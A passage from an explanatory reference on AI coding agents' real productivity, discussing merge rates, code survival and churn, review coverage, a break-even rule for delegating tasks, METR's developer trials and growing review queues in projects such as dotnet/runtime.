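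Popescu and colleagues also found that only 21% of human pull requests received a comment from a person, and that agents' pull requests typically received even fewer comments. A typical agent change on GitHub therefore gets much less discussion than one in dotnet/runtime, so the share of merged agent pull requests there that include human commits, 52.3%, is probably far from typical too. It may be closer to what is normal for large projects with careful reviewers.

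### How long agent-written lines last

If people merge an agent's code without reading it closely, the corrections may come later. Popescu and colleagues looked for such corrections in 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each agent and the same number from people. They took the agent's first real commit in each pull request and checked which of its added lines were still unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later.

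After three days, all the added lines were still in place in nearly half of people's commits, and in a smaller share of every agent's. The difference was still there after one week and after three weeks, but it was small. In random pairs of one commit by a person and one by an agent, the person's kept a larger share of its added lines only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent's did.

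The researchers also measured churn, the amount of code that later commits added or altered in the affected files, relative to all the changed lines. Most human commits had a churn rate below 0.4, while Claude Code's clustered between 0.8 and 1. Agents' churn hardly rose after the third day, which suggests that most of the rework comes early.

Survival is an imperfect measure of mistakes. It is counted from the agent's commit, not from the merge, so a correction that a reviewer requested the next day counts against it. Renaming a variable from `sum` to `total` would also make the lines that use it count as lost, though the arithmetic stays the same. Code in a new project changes quickly whoever writes it. Popescu and colleagues drew their commits from repositories of varying popularity to limit this last problem, but they didn't establish why the lines changed.

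People may check AI-written documentation less closely than code. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) found 119 files in documentation-related pull requests that an agent edited and a person then edited. The person deleted nothing in 41 of these files (34.5%). In 17 files, people deleted more lines than the agent had added. Excluding those 17, an average of 86.8% of the agent's lines remained.

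Yamasaki and colleagues worry that these edits get too little scrutiny, but the agent's text may have been good. They compared only the number of lines added and deleted, so some of the deleted lines may not have been the agent's. The sample also excludes files that no person edited afterwards, and only 3.7% of all files had edits from both an agent and a person.

### What a merge rate can't tell

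Infrastructure code describes servers, networks and access rights so that a program can set them up automatically. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code. It separated pull requests that openly came from an agent from undisclosed ones, which a developer submitted but whose commits contained traces of an agent.

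Undisclosed agent pull requests were merged 87.4% of the time, compared with 78.9% for people's own. Adjusting for size, tool and month reduced the gap from 8.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Within the same repository, however, the undisclosed agent pull requests were merged 4.0 points less often than people's.

Both results can be true at once. Here is an invented case with two repositories, where agents do 4 points worse in each:

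| | People's pull requests | Merged | Agents' pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository that merges readily | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 86% |
| Strict repository | 3,000 | 70% | 100 | 66% |
| Both together | 4,000 | 75% | 1,000 | 84% |

The agents' overall merge rate is 9 points higher because they do most of their work in the repository that merges pull requests readily. Barrak and colleagues found this pattern too. People's own pull requests merged 86.2% of the time in repositories with undisclosed agent work, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

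Openly declared agent pull requests were merged less often, at 76.3% overall and 10.4 percentage points below people's within the same repository. Copilot's merge rate was 86.6% when a developer submitted the agent's commits and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request itself. Claude's rate was nearly the same either way. Developers have more reason to check work they submit under their own name, which would explain Copilot's gap. Bias against declared AI work and a tendency to let agents open pull requests for rougher ideas could also contribute. Differences in the type of change explained none of the gap.

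Even within a repository, the merge rate depends on the agent's history there. *Merged, Not Measured*, the study of 1,262 agent fixes meant to make software faster, found that maintainers merged 31–37% of the fixes where the agent's track record in the repository was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. The merge rate also rose from 33% to 84% as the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had merged before increased. The type of problem, the description, the tests and the reported measurements made no detectable difference.

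Maintainers might trust an agent more after good experiences, or might have learned which tasks to give it. Projects that suit agents would also build up a good record even if nobody learned anything.

Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed than rejected ones did (0.26 against 0.15), even within the same agent and repository. The researchers also reran 23 rejected fixes with a claimed speed-up, and the claim held for only six, compared with 18 of the 30 merged ones. The two sets of tests used different methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that merge decisions partly reflect the quality of the fix.

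A merge doesn't prove that anybody reviewed the code. Amplifying's *GitHub Copilot* (2026), a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, counts 115,560 pull requests that Copilot's agent opened over eight weeks from August to October 2026. Of these, 68.2% were merged, but only 4.2% of the merged ones had any review recorded on GitHub, by a person or a bot.

In a separate sample of 120 merged pull requests, Amplifying found a human review on 64.2%, and on 80.5% of those from company projects or projects with at least ten stars. The two results are too far apart to reconcile, and the small sample may lean towards well-run projects. A missing review also doesn't mean that nobody read the code, since a lone developer can read the diff and merge it without filing a review.

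Copilot's pull requests are merged at almost the same rate overall (68.2%) as in dotnet/runtime (67.9%, leaving out undecided pull requests). But merged agent pull requests in dotnet/runtime averaged 6.9 commits, while Copilot's across GitHub averaged 1.6, so the similar rates involve very different amounts of human work.

### Google DeepMind's 88%

According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code.

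*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Has Begun to 'Improve Itself'. Are We Really Finished?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reports that AI had completed 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September. But only 11.9% of its proposed merges were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The figure comes from the remaining 88.1%.

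The 88% includes changes where an engineer typed three short instructions and the agent wrote every line, as well as changes where people rewrote central parts by hand, so it isn't a rate of human editing like the 52.3% in dotnet/runtime. By the same standard, a dotnet/runtime pull request would probably count if Copilot had acted on three review comments.

Huxiu also reports that AI completes 80–90% of code changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is comparable with Google DeepMind's 91.3%. The 80–90% figure doesn't show how many rounds of instructions the changes took or how much of the code people then rewrote.

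## How long it takes to get a usable change

An instruction that takes ten seconds to type can add half a day to a change if nobody looks at the result until the afternoon. Suppose a maintainer gives the invoice bug to an agent, and the agent returns the version that leaves the loop unchanged and adds `priceOfLast`. These invented figures cover the time from the request to the merge.

| Step | Elapsed minutes | Minutes of a person's work |
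|---|---|---|
| The maintainer writes the request | 3 | 3 |
| The agent runs | 4 | 0 |
| The pull request waits for the maintainer | 300 | 0 |
| The maintainer reads the diff and asks for a fix in the loop itself | 6 | 6 |
| The agent runs again | 2 | 0 |
| The pull request waits again | 60 | 0 |
| The maintainer checks the new diff and merges it | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 377 | 11 |

The shop owner, who is sending out wrong invoices, cares about the six hours and 17 minutes of elapsed time. The maintainer's employer probably cares more about the 11 minutes of working time. A model that answered instantly would cut the elapsed time by six minutes without reducing the working time.

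*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, in which Tang and colleagues found that developers rarely specify a task at the start and instead refine the request as they go. This spreads the time they spend specifying over the whole job and makes it hard to separate from rework.

### When delegating saves working time

The rule in this part is this reference's own, and no study has tested it. Let s be the time a person needs to specify the task, r the time to review the result, f the time to fix it, and d the time to do the whole task without an agent. Let p be the chance that the attempt ends in a usable change. Someone who delegates spends s + r + f in any case, and with probability 1 − p still has to do the task afterwards. The expected working time is

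s + r + f + (1 − p) × d

Doing the task oneself costs d. Delegating is cheaper when the first amount is below the second, which simplifies to

s + r + f < p × d

Here is the rule applied to a one-line bug that is hard to find and a 200-line feature whose author knows the code well. The inputs are illustrative.

| | One-line bug, hard to find | 200-line feature, familiar code |
|---|---|---|
| Specify (s) | 5 min | 20 min |
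| Review (r) | 10 min | 40 min |
| Fix (f) | 5 min | 30 min |
| Do it oneself (d) | 240 min | 120 min |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| s + r + f | 20 min | 90 min |
| p × d | 144 min | 78 min |
| Result of delegating | saves 124 min | loses 12 min |
| Lowest p that breaks even | 8% | 75% |

A bug that would take a person four hours to find is worth delegating even to an agent that fails nine times in ten. Stephen Toub's regular-expression bug was a task of this kind, and the review took five minutes. But if the maintainer already knows which line is wrong, fixing it by hand may take only three minutes. Delegating it would then take longer even if the agent never failed, because describing the bug and reading the diff take two minutes each.

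The feature is close enough to break-even that small changes decide whether using the AI saves time. If the author spends another 20 minutes on the request, and this halves the fixing time and raises p to 0.8, the two sides become 95 and 96 minutes. Raising only p from the original figures, to 0.9, would save 18 minutes. If the author instead watches a 45-minute run, the original left side rises to 135 minutes, and using the AI would take longer than writing the feature by hand even if it always succeeded.

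The rule doesn't account for the effort of switching between tasks, or for how a failed attempt affects the work that follows. The attempt may reveal the cause of a bug, so that doing the task afterwards takes less than d, or it may mislead the person and make the task take longer. If the project requires a second reviewer for everyone's code, r should include only the extra time that reviewer spends on the agent's version.

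### How long the agent runs

Liu and colleagues found that in the first week of June 2026, the median request to GitHub Copilot's agent in Microsoft's two code editors kept it working for 63 seconds. One request in ten took more than six and a half minutes. A small number ran so long that the mean, 6.6 minutes, was higher than the time nine in ten requests took.

Sessions are longer and vary more, since they usually contain several requests. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes, a quarter lasted more than 39 minutes, and a tenth lasted about three hours or more. In sessions with more than one request, the gaps between the agent's reply and the user's next message typically took up 80.1% of the time, the model 13.7%, and tools, such as searches and builds, 2.0%. The gaps include breaks such as lunch as well as time spent reading the diff and trying out the program, so they don't measure review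 time.

A run gets much longer when tools keep failing. About 9% of requests entered a cycle of errors and retries, with a median of 36 model calls, compared with five for an ordinary round of reading, editing and building. Extra computing power can't shorten a run by much, because most calls need the output of the one before. Developers who want to get more done therefore tend to run several agents on separate tasks.

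The strongest models take far longer on hard problems. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes per task, at a cost of $26.54, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It took over four minutes to produce its first word. The tests cover much more than code, so a bug fix could be much quicker.

Paying more can shorten the wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Anthropic offers the model at 2.5 times the speed for double the price. That would cut the 45 minutes to 18 if the model spent all of them generating text. Newer models can also finish sooner. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a task that involves operating a computer, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark doesn't test coding, but newer models are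 probably faster at coding too.

Builds can add more time than the model does. In dotnet/runtime, the agent at first ran a full build before every task, which takes 20 minutes or more. Microsoft found that each exchange therefore took at least half an hour, even when the request was to reword a comment. Without the compulsory build, such exchanges took minutes.

When the agent can't build the code, a person has to pass the errors to it. For Windows-only code, this meant first waiting for the project's automatic checks to fail. Engineers also have to start some checks by hand. Of the human comments on the agent's merged pull requests, 423 (8.3%) were commands to the checking system. These take seconds to write, but each one means another wait while the checks run.

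### From the first draft to the merge

In dotnet/runtime, the median agent pull request that maintainers merged took about two days, and the average took just over a week.

| Merged within | Pull requests so far | Share of all merged |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 14 | 2.6% |
| Four hours | 35 | 6.5% |
| One day | 184 | 34.4% |
| Three days | 308 | 57.6% |
| One week | 391 | 73.1% |
| Two weeks | 452 | 84.5% |
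| Any length of time | 535 | 100% |

The agent's running time can't explain much of this. Three half-hour runs would make up only 3% of a 50-hour wait. Microsoft attributes the longest cases to several rounds of review, outside obstacles and maintainers busy with other things. In the smaller csharp-sdk project, the median was 17.4 hours, and maintainers merged 57.4% of the agent's successful pull requests within a day, compared with 34.4% in dotnet/runtime.

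Shorter runs may still cut the total time by more than the run time saved. A reviewer who gets a corrected version in three minutes is probably still at the desk and can approve it at once. After half an hour, the reviewer may have moved on, and the pull request goes back to waiting. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Microsoft also doesn't report how long people's pull requests take to merge, so it is unclear whether the agent's changes, at two days, merge faster or slower than theirs.

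Rework is common, and each round adds another wait. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 363,624 tasks that developers gave to GitHub's cloud agents in public projects between May 2025 and September 2026. These tasks took 635,886 agent runs, about 1.7 per task. Comments or reviews on an existing pull request triggered 42% of the runs. In one example from Microsoft's VS Code project, the agent addressed a review comment, then had to run again to resolve merge conflicts.

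Agents shorten the wait before work on an issue starts. Of the issues linked to agent pull requests in dotnet/runtime, maintainers assigned 39% to the agent on the day they were filed. Outside contributors had filed about a third of those same-day issues, and a maintainer typically assigned the outside contributors' issues to the agent within 2.7 hours. Another 20% of the linked issues were more than two years old, and some were nine.

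The break-even rule gives the wrong answer for the old issues. Nobody was going to spend d on them, so delegating them saves no working time. It adds some minutes of specifying and reviewing, and the project gets a fix it would otherwise have lacked. Delegating is worthwhile if the fix is worth more than those added minutes.

### How long a flawed patch takes to repair

Estimates of f are rare. The best known comes from a small study that METR published in August 2025. The study used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a basic harness, with the build set up in advance and the maintainers' tests hidden.

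The model's patches passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none of them mergeable as submitted. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a patch up to standard. For the four that had passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes, and none was below 15 minutes.

All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other quality problems, and one didn't work properly despite passing. Any one of these would be quick to fix, but every patch in the sample had at least three kinds of problem, so the time added up.

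Under the break-even rule, if 42 minutes of work always makes the patch usable, p is 1 and d is 78 minutes, which leaves 36 minutes for writing the request and reviewing the result. For a patch that passed the tests, 52 minutes are left. Delegating could therefore have saved a little time on average, but a maintainer who needed half an hour to understand the agent's code would have saved almost none.

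METR calls the repair times very rough. Its staff estimated them by comparing each patch with the human one, without making the repairs. The projects also have unusually strict rules on documentation and tests. The model is now several generations old, and project-specific prompts might have prevented many of the faults. METR's later, larger review, in which maintainers judged 296 patches, didn't estimate repair times in minutes, and there seem to be no such estimates for the 2026 models.

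### METR's trial with experienced developers

The same issues came from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial that measured total working time directly. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed the tasks first, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models.

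With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The Decoder (2025) reports that the developers had predicted a 24% speed-up and still believed AI was making them faster. Developers' own estimates of the time they save are evidently poor evidence about these tools, which is a reason to discount the many survey-based claims of large gains.

The trial is dated, since its tools are from February to June 2025. It was narrow even then, with only sixteen participants, who knew their projects so well that d was unusually low, as with the 200-line feature in the example above. Someone new to a project has more to gain from AI tools. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools are useless in general, when its own tests had found that models could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

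METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 min |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 min |
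| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 min |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the true effect is larger than these numbers, because the developers with the most to gain from AI stayed away. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

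METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Measurements of working time also became unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long the first task had taken. Running several agents at once made it harder to assign time to each task.

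Developers also told METR that they picked different tasks when they had an agent, and that the quality of the results sometimes differed. An hour saved on a task chosen because it suits AI may be worth less than an hour saved on the most urgent task.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat useful for choosing which tasks to delegate, even if they overestimate the gain. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%, though that result is probably partly due to luck.

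METR is changing the design and may give developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial with the agents of late 2026. These agents are much better than those in either trial, so working time per task has probably fallen since, though by how much is a guess.

### Where the waiting has gone

Toub had only his phone with him on the January 2026 flight when he requested the 112-file clean-up. By the time he landed, he had used Copilot to open nine pull requests in dotnet/runtime. They included the clean-up, a fix for an overflow in file buffering, a change to the JSON library that added 8,359 lines, and several attempts to make code faster. One of the attempts to make code faster started before take-off as a conversation with Copilot about possible approaches.

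Toub estimates that changes of this complexity need at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review each, so the nine created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open despite his reminders. The team eventually merged seven. It closed one because the issue behind it wasn't worth fixing, and the other because its data structure didn't suit the purpose, a problem the agent had noted in its own description.

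For the team as a whole, the flight was probably still worth it. Review took roughly 40 to 80 minutes for each of the seven merged changes, and Toub thought the clean-up alone would have taken him a couple of hours by hand. The reviewers would also have had to read these changes if a person had written them, though the changes would have arrived over weeks. Toub says the person who starts the agents feels productive while the reviewers feel overwhelmed.

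When reviews queue up, a pull request can take much longer to merge than its review time alone. Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day and needs 40 minutes per pull request. If agents and colleagues open three a day, the reviewer just about keeps up. At five a day, the queue grows by two every day, and after ten working days it holds 20 pull requests, nearly seven days of reviewing. A faster agent only adds to the queue, but cutting the time per review to 24 minutes would let the reviewer handle five a day.

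Pull requests in dotnet/runtime seem to have been queuing for review. Toub opened an average of 16 a month there from May to September 2025, counting the agent's, and 35 a month from October to March. The 112 agent drafts that expired without a review also suggest a queue. But the number of people who commented on the agent's pull requests did grow, from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026.

Company data suggest the same shift on a larger scale. *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review, cites measurements by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026, Faros AI's data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to *Vibe Coding*, individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

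That would be strong evidence that the delay has moved to reviewers, but the data are observational, so the growth in review time could partly come from larger changes or from teams that were already expanding. The review is also a second-hand source and not always reliable. It describes METR's follow-up as leaving the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but METR's own figure for them went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

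To deal with the queue, Microsoft has AI do part of the reviewing. Copilot automatically reviews every pull request in dotnet/runtime, and in February 2026 the team added a more thorough review tool based on the team's past discussions. Toub says the automatic reviews catch real problems, but he wants them to do more to direct people's attention to design. He doesn't report how much reviewing time they save.

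AI review has spread quickly on GitHub. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* puts Copilot's share at more than one in five reviews on the site. Copilot leaves comments in 71% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review. GitHub recently switched it to a stronger reasoning model, which raised positive feedback from developers by 6% but made reviews take 16% longer.

GitHub considers that a good tradeoff, and it probably is, because an automated review can run while people do other work. It can catch a missing test before a person opens the diff, which saves a round of rework and waiting. But someone has to decide which comments matter, and a reviewer who is responsible for the change will often read the whole diff anyway. GitHub does not report human review time or time to merge with and without its tool, so the effect on total time is unknown.

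If an agent works overnight, the person loses no working time, so it matters little whether the run takes five minutes or 45. But the result may be larger, and a larger result is likely to take longer to review. The rule above suggests that overnight runs are most useful when the result is quick to check compared with the effort of producing it. Examples are finding the cause of a bug and speeding up code that has a trustworthy benchmark. A new feature with many design choices usually doesn't meet that condition.

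Most projects have little or no backlog of agent work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular repositories and found that the median repository received only one or two in three months. At that rate, a maintainer can review each one on the day it arrives. The review load is heavy in a small number of projects that use agents a lot, and it falls on the few people there who know the code well enough to approve a change.
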